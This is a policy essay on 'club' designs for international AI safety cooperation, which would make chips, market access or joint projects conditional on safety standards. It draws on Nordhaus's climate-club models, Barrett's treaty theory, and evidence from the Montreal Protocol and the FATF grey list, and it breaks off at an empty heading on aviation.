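# Club designs for AI safety: making chips, markets and joint projects conditional on safety standards

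## What would make AI safety cooperation excludable?

In a club design for AI safety, a group of states agree on safety rules for AI and reserve a benefit for the states that keep them. Depending on the proposal, that benefit is access to advanced computer chips, the right to sell into members' markets, or a place in a shared AI project. All the proposals respond to the same problem, which is that safer AI protects people in every country, including those whose governments did nothing to bring it about, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others.

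The reasoning behind these designs comes from the economics of the 1960s and had nothing to do with computers.

### Public goods and swimming pools

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. The examples here come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

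| | Owner can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One user leaves less for the next** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **One user leaves as much for the next** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. Even someone who would gladly pay for clean air does better if the neighbours pay instead, and if enough people reason this way, the air stays dirty. Many economists of the 1950s, including Paul Samuelson, concluded that only a government could supply public goods, because it can tax people who would rather not contribute.

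James Buchanan, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize, doubted the choice was so stark. His 1965 article "An Economic Theory of Clubs" dealt with goods that people share in groups, and its standard example is a swimming pool. Few families want to pay for their own pool, but a hundred families can share one. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains why the families have to decide the size of the pool and the number of members at the same time. Suppose the pool costs $10,000 a year and the members split the bill equally. With a hundred members, each pays $100. One more member saves everybody else about a dollar but makes the pool slightly more crowded. The club should keep admitting people until the crowding added by one more would bother each member more than the money saved is worth. A larger pool can take more members before it reaches that point, but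 it costs more.

None of this works unless the club can exclude people who don't contribute. If people expect to get into a swimming pool anyway, they will hesitate to share its cost, which is why Buchanan called his theory one "of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". He thought excludability depends more on law than on a good's physical properties. As Marciano recounts in *James Buchanan* (2021), he held that a club could in principle supply even a lighthouse or a vaccine, provided that property rights barred free riders from the benefit. He also expected cooperation to come more easily in small groups, where each person's conduct visibly affects what the others do, than in large ones, where people treat everyone else's behaviour as beyond their influence.

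That last point is mildly encouraging for AI, since only a few countries develop the most capable systems. The point about property law is much less encouraging, because a swimming club can call the police, but states have no police above them. Under principles of sovereignty dating to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, states are bound only by agreements they consent to. The members of a club of states therefore have to enforce any exclusion themselves, using things they control.

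### Why one country's restraint protects the others

Restraint in AI development can mean testing a model before release, holding it back if the tests go badly, or not building it at all. If one country's restraint prevents an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful AI system, the rest of the world benefits too. But the burden falls on that country, whose companies ship later and may lose some investors and engineers. Blomquist and colleagues place this at the core of the incentive problem, writing that the gains from safety work spread globally "while development costs remain local". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern among companies, each of which benefits from its competitors' precautions and would rather not pay for its own.

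A hypothetical case shows how strong the incentive to free-ride is. Suppose each of ten identical states gives up 3 units by keeping a safety standard, and by doing so lowers the expected losses of all ten, itself included, by 1 unit each. If all ten comply, each has a net gain of 7 units. But a state that drops out while the other nine comply gains 9 and gives up nothing. Every state faces the same incentive, so all ten may drop out and gain nothing.

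Competition makes this worse, because a state that holds back may also lose ground to a rival. In *Chips for Peace*, a proposal for a chip-based club led by the United States and its allies, O'Keefe (2024) worries that states will loosen their laws to attract capital and talent. CeSIA, a French research centre, likewise warns in its AI safety textbook of a race to the bottom among countries that fear falling behind. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that even a complete halt by the leading country would probably fail, because the second-place country would catch up and keep going. MIRI's concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

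In September 2024, a group of scientists meeting in Venice called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good, in a statement reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. AI safety only partly fits the economic definition of a public good, and the ways it doesn't fit affect how a club would have to work.

A country that regulates AI protects its own citizens first, so a large enough country might find regulation worthwhile whatever others do. Economists call a group containing such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers could be in this position, supplying some safety to the world by protecting themselves. Without any cooperation, there would probably be too little restraint, but there is no reason to expect none at all.

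A second complication is that many of the tools of safety are excludable. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and a laboratory can keep a technique secret. It may well want to, because methods for understanding or controlling a model often help to make it more capable. But safety knowledge is close to the worst thing a club could withhold from outsiders, because an outsider building powerful AI without good safety methods endangers the members too.

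The third complication matters most, I think it fair to say, for anyone who reasons about AI by analogy with climate change.

For some AI risks, a single reckless project could undo everyone else's caution. Blomquist and colleagues call this a weakest-link problem and compare it with disease control, where an outbreak in one unmonitored place can spread everywhere. Climate change is different, because each tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting helps a little, whatever its neighbours do.

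The ten states face a different choice if each gains 10 units when all of them comply and nothing when even one does not. The last state then has no reason to hold out, since it would lose its own 7 units along with everyone else's. But a state that expects just one other to cheat has no reason to comply. The problem is now trust rather than free-riding in the strict sense. Real AI risks probably lie somewhere between the two versions, and a state may also be tempted to cheat because it hopes to win the race outright. An AI club covering half the world's advanced development might achieve much less than half the benefit of a full one, whereas a climate club covering half the world's emissions achieves roughly half.

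Safety research needs a club far less than restraint does. A breakthrough in checking what an AI system will do could help everyone, and one rich country could pay for the work alone.

### What the club withholds

A club bundles a commitment to AI safety with a separate benefit that its members can withhold from other states. A state that wants the benefit has to meet the admission standard, which is what the club requires it to do about AI safety to join and stay in. Safety itself is still not excludable, because if members prevent a catastrophe, they prevent it for non-members too.

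Let $c$ be what a state gives up by meeting the standard, $d$ the extra safety it gets from complying, and $b$ the value of the benefit reserved for members. Without a club, the state complies only if $d > c$, whereas with one it complies if $d + b > c$. Neither condition includes the safety that other states provide, because the state gets that whether or not it complies. In the first version of the ten-state example, $c$ is 3 and $d$ is 1, so the withheld benefit has to be worth more than 2.

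This arrangement does not require governments to agree about the danger. A government that thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated will put $d$ near zero, and arguments about shared responsibility will not persuade it, but it may still want the chips. But a government that expects decisive military or economic power from unrestrained development will put $c$ very high, and the club may have nothing to offer that outweighs it.

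Members of Buchanan's swimming club pay for the pool they use, whereas members of an AI club would meet safety standards and receive chips, market access or joint projects in return. A swimming club turns people away to prevent crowding, but an AI club would want every state with serious AI capabilities to join, and would exclude states mainly to give them a reason to do so. Exclusion from an AI club could also leave a state worse off than before if it lost access to chips it could previously buy, while building a private pool takes nothing from the neighbours.

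AI proposals therefore most resemble a later version of the theory, which the economist William Nordhaus (2015) set out in *Climate Clubs*. His club would put tariffs on imports from countries that stayed out of a climate agreement. Nordhaus calls this an external penalty, meaning one imposed in an area unconnected with the original problem. His example is a whaling treaty whose members tax imports from a country that keeps hunting whales. With an internal penalty, members would respond to bad behaviour by cutting their own contributions. For AI, that would mean punishing a reckless country by becoming reckless too, a threat that a government worried about catastrophe would hardly want to carry out.

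Nordhaus lists four main conditions for a successful club:

1. There is a resource resembling a public good that the members can share.
2. The arrangement, including the dues, leaves each member better off.
3. Members can exclude or penalise non-members at fairly low cost to themselves.
4. The membership is stable, in that nobody wants to leave.

The trading system comes close to meeting these conditions. Its members get access to one another's markets and in return keep their own trade barriers low. Members of a military alliance get security and in return share the burden of providing it.

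AI is a less obvious fit. Chips, for example, are rivalrous because a chip in one country's data centre is not available to another country, so members would share permission to buy chips. Excluding a customer also costs the seller a sale. Stability depends on what a departing member can keep, and O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme might let a state collect chips or a model's trained parameters and then leave with them. The later sections test AI against all four conditions.

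The proposals mostly rely on three benefits. In a chip-based club such as O'Keefe's, states that fail to meet the standard lose access to the advanced chips and data centres needed to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. In a market-based club, members refuse AI services, or goods made with AI, from countries that do not meet the standard. In a joint project, members pool their most advanced work and share the results. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, whose benefits would go to the signatories.

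Withholding chips from a non-member penalises it, as a tariff would, but also makes it harder for that country to build dangerous AI, because chips are an input to AI development. MIRI relies heavily on this second effect, arguing that many of the problems posed by outsiders disappear if they have no chips.

### Clubs, treaties and pledges

A universal treaty is one of two more familiar ways for governments to cooperate on AI. It is open to all states, and its authority depends largely on how many consent to it. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* is one example. It would first set out common objectives, including reducing global risks and distributing AI's benefits, and then add protocols on particular problems. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also calls for a universal framework, with the United Nations at its centre, and discusses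 "technological blockades" among the trends affecting global cooperation. A club that withholds chips would look much like such a blockade to countries outside it.

The case for universal membership is strongest where everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. CeSIA quotes James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, defending China's invitation to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on the grounds that Britain could not keep its public safe while excluding a leading AI nation. But a universal treaty has to attract every government, including those that would rather let others do the work. If staying out carries no penalty, the terms tend to weaken to what the least willing government will accept. Nordhaus blames this kind of free-riding for the failure of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

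A voluntary pledge requires even less. Governments declare what they intend to do, and they face no penalty if they refuse to sign or don't follow through. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, even though it contained no substantial commitments on safety, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Pledges can still be useful for agreeing on terms or finding out who is interested, but they don't change the calculation for the ten states.

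Whatever its legal form, an agreement works as a club if states that stay outside give up something they want. States could found a club by treaty, and a club could be open to any country willing to keep its rules, as O'Keefe's would be to most. MIRI's proposed halt is a treaty that aims for participation at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it offers members access to supervised computing power and bans imports of AI services from countries that stay out.

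## How does a climate club get countries to join?

The climate club that Nordhaus proposed in 2015 has two rules. Each member makes its emitters pay at least an agreed price for every tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax, a permit market or both. All members also charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus thought a tariff of a few percent could be enough to get countries to join, provided the carbon price wasn't too high.

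### What a country does on its own

Suppose that countries differ only in size. Country $i$ has a share $\theta_i$ of world output $Q_w$, and its share of the world's climate damage is the same. Its welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers:

$$W_i = \theta_i Q_w - \alpha \mu_i^2 \theta_i Q_w - \gamma \theta_i \Big(E_i + \sum_{j \neq i} E_j\Big)$$

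Here $\mu_i$ is the fraction of its emissions that the country cuts, and $\alpha$ sets how expensive cuts are. Because $\mu_i$ is squared, each further cut costs more than the last. $\gamma$ is the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more tonne does to the whole world. The large bracket adds the country's own emissions, $E_i$, to everybody else's.

The government controls only $\mu_i$. If it avoids a tonne of emissions, the world saves $\gamma$, but the country itself saves only $\theta_i \gamma$. It will therefore keep cutting until the last tonne costs $\theta_i \gamma$ to avoid, and then stop. To derive this formally, let $\sigma$ be emissions per unit of output before any cuts. Setting the derivative of $W_i$ with respect to $\mu_i$ to zero gives $2\alpha\mu_i = \theta_i \gamma \sigma$. Dividing both sides by $\sigma$ turns the left side into the cost of the last tonne avoided,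 which is also the carbon price the country would choose:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i \gamma$$

A country with a tenth of world output would therefore charge its emitters $2.50 a tonne when the global damage is $25.

Weighting each country's carbon price by its size gives a world average of $\gamma \sum_i \theta_i^2$. The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, a common measure of industry concentration. It is 10% for ten equal countries and 50% for two, so free-riding does less harm when a few large countries account for most of the problem. With actual national outputs the index is about 12%, so without cooperation the average carbon price would be about 12% of the efficient level. Nordhaus's more detailed 2010 model, with 12 regions and many periods, gave 11%.

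### Why agreements without penalties stay small or shallow

Two countries can do better by setting their carbon price together, because they then count the damage to both, and each gains from the other's extra effort. The same reasoning seems to apply to adding a third country, then a fourth, until the whole world has joined.

*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) shows why this fails. In its model, every country gains $b$ from each unit of emissions cut anywhere, and a country that cuts $q$ units pays $\tfrac{1}{2}cq^2$. A country acting alone cuts $b/c$ units. Members of a club of $K$ countries count the benefit to all $K$, so each cuts $Kb/c$. If a member leaves, it goes back to cutting $b/c$, and the remaining members each reduce their cuts to $(K-1)b/c$. A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving only if $K^2 - 4K + 3 \leq 0$, so the club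 can have at most three members, however many countries there are.

With ten countries, and both constants set to 1, the formulas give these payoffs:

| Size of club | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A club of all ten gives every country 50, more than five times the 9.5 each gets if nobody cooperates. But a country gains most by leaving this club, because it escapes an expensive commitment while the other nine still make deep cuts. In Nordhaus's own version, where several clubs can exist at once, ten identical countries end up in five pairs. The average carbon price is then twice the price without cooperation, but only a fifth of the efficient level.

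Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. He draws on the economist Scott Barrett's work on self-enforcing treaties, which hold together without an outside authority. Barrett (1994) concluded that such treaties can do little to improve on non-cooperation when many countries share a resource. According to *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), a treaty is self-enforcing only if no country can gain by staying out, no party can gain by breaking the rules, and the others would want to punish any party that defects.

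That last requirement is the hardest to meet in a large treaty. If the only available punishment is to stop cooperating, 199 countries would have to give up the benefits of one another's efforts to punish a single defector. They would do better to overlook the offence or renegotiate, and a government thinking of defecting can see this in advance. Barrett proved that under these conditions almost universal cooperation can last only when the total gains from it are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed". So a treaty without other penalties can require a lot of a few countries, or it can include nearly every country and require little more than they would have done anyway.

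Barrett also showed that the problem would remain even if every government honoured every treaty it signed, because governments would still be free not to sign.

Real countries differ far more than those in the equations, which might have allowed some cooperation to survive. Nordhaus tested this by running his simulation without penalties, starting with a coalition of the countries that originally had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The coalition collapsed in every run.

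### The American decision at $25 a tonne

Nordhaus then added the tariff. In his worked example, the club requires a carbon price of $25 a tonne, equal to the assumed global damage from each tonne. All the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year, at 2011 prices.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
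|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year. It would spend an extra $11.6 billion on emission cuts but avoid only $3.4 billion more in damage, since most of the benefit of American cuts goes to other countries.

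With a 4% tariff, America loses $15.6 billion if it stays outside the club, because members tax its exports. If it joins, it avoids that loss and gains $36.7 billion from taxing imports from countries still outside. Joining is therefore worth $52.3 billion, or $44.1 billion after subtracting the $8.2 billion.

More than two thirds of the $52.3 billion comes from imposing the penalty, and the rest from avoiding it. The income from imposing it would shrink as more countries joined and disappear once all of them had. But in this example, even if the United States earned nothing from its own tariffs, avoiding the penalty would still leave it $7.4 billion a year better off inside the club.

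### A penalty that pays the punisher

One reason the tariff succeeds where Barrett's treaties struggle is that it lets members punish a country through trade while keeping up their own emission cuts.

The second reason is that members gain from imposing the tariff. Most sanctions hurt both sides. When Europe restricts trade with Russian energy companies, for example, European consumers pay more for energy. But a small tariff can benefit a large economy that imposes it. The country buys fewer imports, so foreign sellers have to lower their prices to keep selling there. As long as the tariff is small enough, the country gains more from the lower prices and the tax revenue than it loses in trade, and so has no reason to exempt outsiders. Nordhaus relied on estimates of this effect for each pair of regions. The first reason also applies to a refusal to sell chips, but the second probably doesn't,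 since the seller loses a sale.

In Nordhaus's calculations, the penalty was also roughly proportionate to the harm a country does by staying out, which he found surprising. When the United States stays out, it emits about 800 million tonnes more a year and does $16 billion of extra damage to other countries. If all those countries imposed a 2% tariff on it, the United States would lose $10 billion. Across the 15 regions in his model, the harm each would do by staying out totals $124 billion, and the penalties total $102 billion.

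A tariff on the carbon content of imports misses most emissions, though it is the more common proposal and might seem fairer. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a tax at foreign borders would barely affect its coal plants. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that even ideally designed carbon taxes at the border would achieve only 3.4% of what an efficient global carbon price could. They point out that foreign firms have little reason to become cleaner if the tax depends on the average for their whole national industry. Nordhaus's uniform tariff is instead meant to make governments join.

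### Why asking too much shrinks the club

To see how far the American example generalises, Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, some single countries and others groups such as the European Union. He tried 44 combinations of four required carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100) and eleven tariffs from zero to 10%. In each case he set the required carbon price equal to the assumed global damage per tonne.

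For each combination he looked for a stable coalition, meaning one that no region or group of regions would gain by leaving or joining. The computer started with some set of members, picked a group of regions at random and switched each one from member to non-member or the reverse. If every region in the group gained, the computer kept the change. The search ended when no group would gain by switching. Of the 44 combinations, 38 produced a stable coalition, and the other six cycled among coalitions of similar size.

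No region joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 3% or more was enough for the club to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, the club captured nearly all of them once the tariff reached 5%. But at $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and at lower tariffs the club achieved very little.

Even with full participation, the $25 club would cut emissions by only 18% and the $50 club by 36%. The $100 club would have cut them by 72% if every country had joined.

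A high carbon price is a problem for the club because it raises the cost of joining without increasing the harm from the tariff on countries that stay out. A country that suffers a tenth of global damage would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join the $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join the $100 club. In the simple model at the start of this section, where costs rise with the square of the cut, the net cost of joining the $100 club is sixteen times that of joining the $25 club.

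Once some countries accept the tariff, fewer markets impose it, so the penalty weakens and others have less reason to stay. At medium tariff rates, the average global carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50.

Countries also differ in the carbon price they want the club to require. If emissions cause $25 of global damage a tonne and the tariff is 5%, South Africa would do best with a required price of $9, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the European Union with $38. Countries began to drop out when the required price exceeded $34. Every region preferred a weak club to no club.

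Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, the European Union in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. The countries that joined most often trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply. Countries with carbon-intensive economies face large costs whether or not they join, so some of the countries with the most emissions to cut are among the hardest to recruit.

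### Can members pay others to join?

If South Africa loses by joining and everybody else gains, the others could presumably compensate it. Nordhaus ruled out such compensation because he worried that once members can redistribute the gains, they will never stop arguing over them. He did make an exception for very poor countries, which he would excuse from the obligations until their incomes rose.

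He gives the example of three regions that gain 300 units by cooperating, where any two can vote on how to divide the gain among all three. They begin with 100 each. Regions one and two then agree to take 110 each, leaving 80 for region three. Region three can then offer region one 120, keep 100 for itself and leave 80 for region two. Some pair can always do better by changing the division, so no agreement is stable.

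Nordhaus calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome" and thinks the Kyoto Protocol had it because negotiators had to divide a fixed total of emission permits among countries. A single carbon price for all countries leaves them less to argue about.

Dutta and Mateen reach nearly the opposite conclusion about payments. Their club pays non-members according to how much they cut emissions, which raises membership from three countries to about half the world. If every country, member or not, can pay every other, there is an outcome in which all of them join and cut emissions to the efficient level. With ten countries and the same constants as in the table above, total cuts rise from 16 units with no payments to 55 when the club pays non-members and 100 when any country can pay any other.

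The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions. In Nordhaus's example, a majority can reopen the division at any time, and the payments buy nothing. In Dutta and Mateen's model, the payments buy extra emissions cuts. The model also assumes that the club acts as a single player, which rules out the kind of betrayal Nordhaus feared. So the danger seems to come more from letting members renegotiate payments freely than from the payments themselves. Even without renegotiation, countries that promise payments simultaneously may each hold back in the hope that another will pay. Dutta and Mateen find that this problem goes away if countries make their promises one after another.

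A club can also use both tariffs and payments. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes a 2025 proposal by Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri that combines conditional market access with a global fund to redistribute border tax revenue.

### What the model assumes, and what later work changed

Nordhaus described his results as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. They depend on several simplifications. Countries choose whether to join one global club and cannot form a rival one. They decide once, and each government makes the choice it believes will maximise national income, regardless of ideology or electoral concerns. Non-members do not retaliate, because the treaty would come with changes to trade law that allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

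He also assumes that each tonne of carbon does about the same damage. He notes that if there were a catastrophic threshold, a coalition that kept emissions just below it might survive one country leaving, but not several countries moving in and out. This caveat matters for the weakest-link risks of AI.

Allowing a second agreement does not seem to make cooperation work without penalties. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett's pessimistic result still holds with two agreements when there are many countries.

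The assumption about governments' motives is harder to test. In a discussion with Nordhaus and Barrett published as *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (2021), the trade economist Pinelopi Goldberg pointed out that governments have often used tariffs for geopolitical purposes, and doubted that they could keep a climate tariff separate from those purposes. She also objected that the tariffs would hurt poor countries that emit very little. She preferred to start with an agreement among the five largest emitters, which others could join later without facing penalties before then.

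Most of the later modelling has concentrated on retaliation. Hagen and Schneider found in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection* that tariffs can reduce cooperation if the targets respond with their own. An earlier version of the study, *Boon or Bane?*, describes a threshold for the club's initial size, below which retaliation breaks the coalition up completely and above which the tariffs attract new members. Hagen and Schneider consider both Europe and the United States indispensable. Even a club that grows may leave its members and others poorer because of lost trade.

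Drawing on similar work with Astrid Dannenberg, Barrett said in the same discussion that tariffs can get every country to join under two conditions. The first is that a country gains less from free-riding than it would lose in a trade war, and the second is that enough countries have already promised to impose the tariffs. A treaty could secure the second condition by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries had ratified it, so that no country would have to start a trade war alone.

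Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more optimistic. Their model has 18 industries and allows non-members to retaliate. A core group commits to the club first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. With the European Union and the United States as the core, every country joins as long as the required carbon price is no higher than $53 a tonne. Adding China to the core raises the limit to $89. Global emissions would then fall by 28%, which is 68% of the reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon price would bring. With the European Union alone as the core, the club would achieve 33% of that ideal reduction. Since every country joins, none pays the penalty tariffs.

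The contrast with Hagen and Schneider probably arises partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour take the core's commitment as given, so the countries that matter most never choose whether to join. There is some reason to doubt that China would volunteer. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) finds that the United States and the European Union would gain by leading a club of a somewhat different design, but that China would not.

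Iverson's design is meant for a club that stays small. The leading countries choose their own carbon price, and everyone else must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The leaders set that fraction just low enough that the others comply without retaliating. They also have a reason to set a higher price for themselves, because doing so raises the price others must charge. In the simulations, an ordinary club of only the United States and the European Union achieves 9% of the efficient level of emission cuts, compared with 7% when every country acts alone. The tiered version achieves 32%, with other countries charging 43% of the leaders' price. The estimate depends on guessing correctly how much pressure countries will tolerate before they start a trade war.

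Nordhaus later revised the finding that a club cannot demand very much. His original model covers a single period, with the technology of 2011. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021) extends the analysis over many periods and adds rapid progress in low-carbon technology. In this model, a club can meet the ambitious goals of international climate policy if it has both tariffs and cheaper technology. Tariffs alone cannot support deep cuts because complying costs too much, and countries still free-ride if technology gets cheaper but there are no tariffs. In the notation used earlier for AI clubs, the tariff raises $b$, the value of being a member, while better technology lowers $c$, the cost of meeting the standard.

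## Have clubs that restrict access changed what countries do?

No group of governments has tried Nordhaus's club. *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026) reviewed 136 publications on climate clubs and found no existing club with binding rules and penalties, let alone a common tariff against outsiders. Evidence on whether exclusion works must therefore come mostly from other fields, and AI proposals usually draw on ozone protection, banking, aviation and nuclear trade. For example, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) models its proposed AI organisation on bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and banking.

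| | What a country can lose | How it keeps access | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** (1987) | Trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Join, or show that it keeps the rules anyway | The member states, at their meetings |
| **Financial Action Task Force lists** (current form since 2010) | Quick and cheap dealings with foreign banks | Adequate laws on money laundering and terrorist financing | Evaluators from other governments, then the task force's members |
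| **Aviation safety audits** (since 1992) | New air routes | A competent national safety regulator | The US regulator; a UN agency runs separate audits |
| **Nuclear trade rules** (since 1970) | Reactors, fuel and equipment | No weapons, and open nuclear sites to inspectors | International inspectors, and the exporting states |
| **G7 Climate Club** (2023) | Almost nothing | Endorse the club's aims | Nobody |
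| **EU carbon border levy** (charges from 2026) | Untaxed sales of carbon-intensive goods to the EU | Pay a carbon price at home | EU authorities |

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which in the 1980s were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics cleaning. The treaty's trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them by 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as air conditioners. A non-member is exempt from these bans if the members decide, from data it submits, that it is fully complying anyway, so the penalty depends on what a country does rather than on whether it has signed.

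South Korea is probably the best evidence that the bans mattered. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Korean factories made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% a year later, and could probably have supplied all of them. Korea still joined the Protocol in 1992, although it expected replacing the chemicals to cost much more than any aid it would receive. Staying out would have put its access to American and European markets at risk, and it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989.

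The threat to those exports was weaker than it looked. Most electronics were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and members had only promised to study whether they could ban such goods. In 1993, after Korea had joined, an expert panel advised against a ban. CFCs used to clean a circuit board leave no detectable trace, and where tests could find a residue, the tests were too expensive to justify the ban.

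India and China refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. Few developing countries other than Mexico joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Once those two joined, the market outside the treaty was so small that the trade bans gave almost every other country a reason to join. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people in total. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund.

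The bans explain much less about the rich countries that acted first. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch found that countries' cuts in the late 1980s were what one would expect had they acted separately, with national income and preferences explaining most of the variation. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. DuPont, the largest US producer, also had reason to welcome the treaty because its CFC patents had expired and it hoped to sell the replacements, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

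*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little evidence that countries tended to follow their main trading partners into the treaty, as they should have if trade pressure had driven membership generally. Korea may have been unusual in how much it stood to lose.

The bans were also meant to stop manufacturers from moving to non-member countries and exporting from there. Duncan Brack, who studied the Protocol's trade rules in the 1990s, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more. Very few factories moved, but they had few places to go because nearly every country had joined the treaty. Smuggling was a bigger problem, reaching an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year by 1997.

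### Banking

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. It has 39 members and no legal power over anybody. Its evaluators grade each country's laws and how well they work. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and if it doesn't, the FATF may put it on a public list. Most listed countries go on what bankers call the grey list, which carries no formal penalty.

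Banks impose the penalty. Their regulators require them to check risky customers more closely and fine them if they don't. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for breaches of money laundering rules and sanctions. The list gives banks a simple measure of risk, so payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop dealing with the country. The governments behind the FATF do not have to agree on sanctions or pay for them, which avoids Barrett's problem of treaty members being unwilling to punish one another.

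The political scientist Julia Morse has studied how the FATF's list affects national laws. Before the current list began in 2010, about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing, she said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Six years later, more than 100 did. The chance of adopting such a law within 60 months was nearly 100% for listed countries and about 25% for countries the FATF never listed.

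States often join a club because they already comply, which makes the club look more effective than it is. The FATF's list selects for the opposite, because countries are listed for having weak laws. None of the countries it went on to list had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the others, but strong laws later became more common among the listed countries than among the rest. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, were slower to adopt such laws than many listed countries.

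A listed country also gets a detailed plan and close monitoring, which might have produced the new laws without any financial pressure. But Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that the countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest. In several of them, banks lobbied their own governments for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. Morse also found that international banks moved resources away from listed states.

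*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes earlier findings on the financial damage from listing as mixed and sometimes weak. One study of 38 tax havens and another of 126 countries found no consistent harm, while a third, using monthly payments data, found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that grey-listing cuts inflows of money by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, with the losses concentrated in poorer countries and those most open to trade. They think that annual data hid the effect in some earlier studies and that banks often react before the official announcement.

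The disagreement matters less for a club's designers because a finance minister who expects the list to hurt will try to get the country off it, whether or not the expectation is right. But a threat that works mainly through fear could stop working if governments came to believe the sceptical studies.

Leaving the list brings back only 40–70% of the lost inflows, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. This gives a country more reason to avoid being listed but less reason to reform once it is. It also means the FATF cannot fully control its penalty. Morse mentions Vanuatu and Nauru, where for a time no international bank would operate.

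Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa came off FATF's grey list in October 2025 after completing their action plans (FATF, 2025). FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the list in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), and Algeria and Namibia came off in June.

Much depends on who judges the countries, as the European Commission's attempt at its own list shows. In February 2019 the Commission named 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments objected, and within a month the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list.

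It is much less clear whether any of this has reduced crime. Morse says that terrorist attacks tend to decline after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but she cannot show that the law caused the decline. There is little good data on money laundering. The FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in 2025, puts more weight on results, presumably because passing a law proved easier than making it work.

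### Aviation

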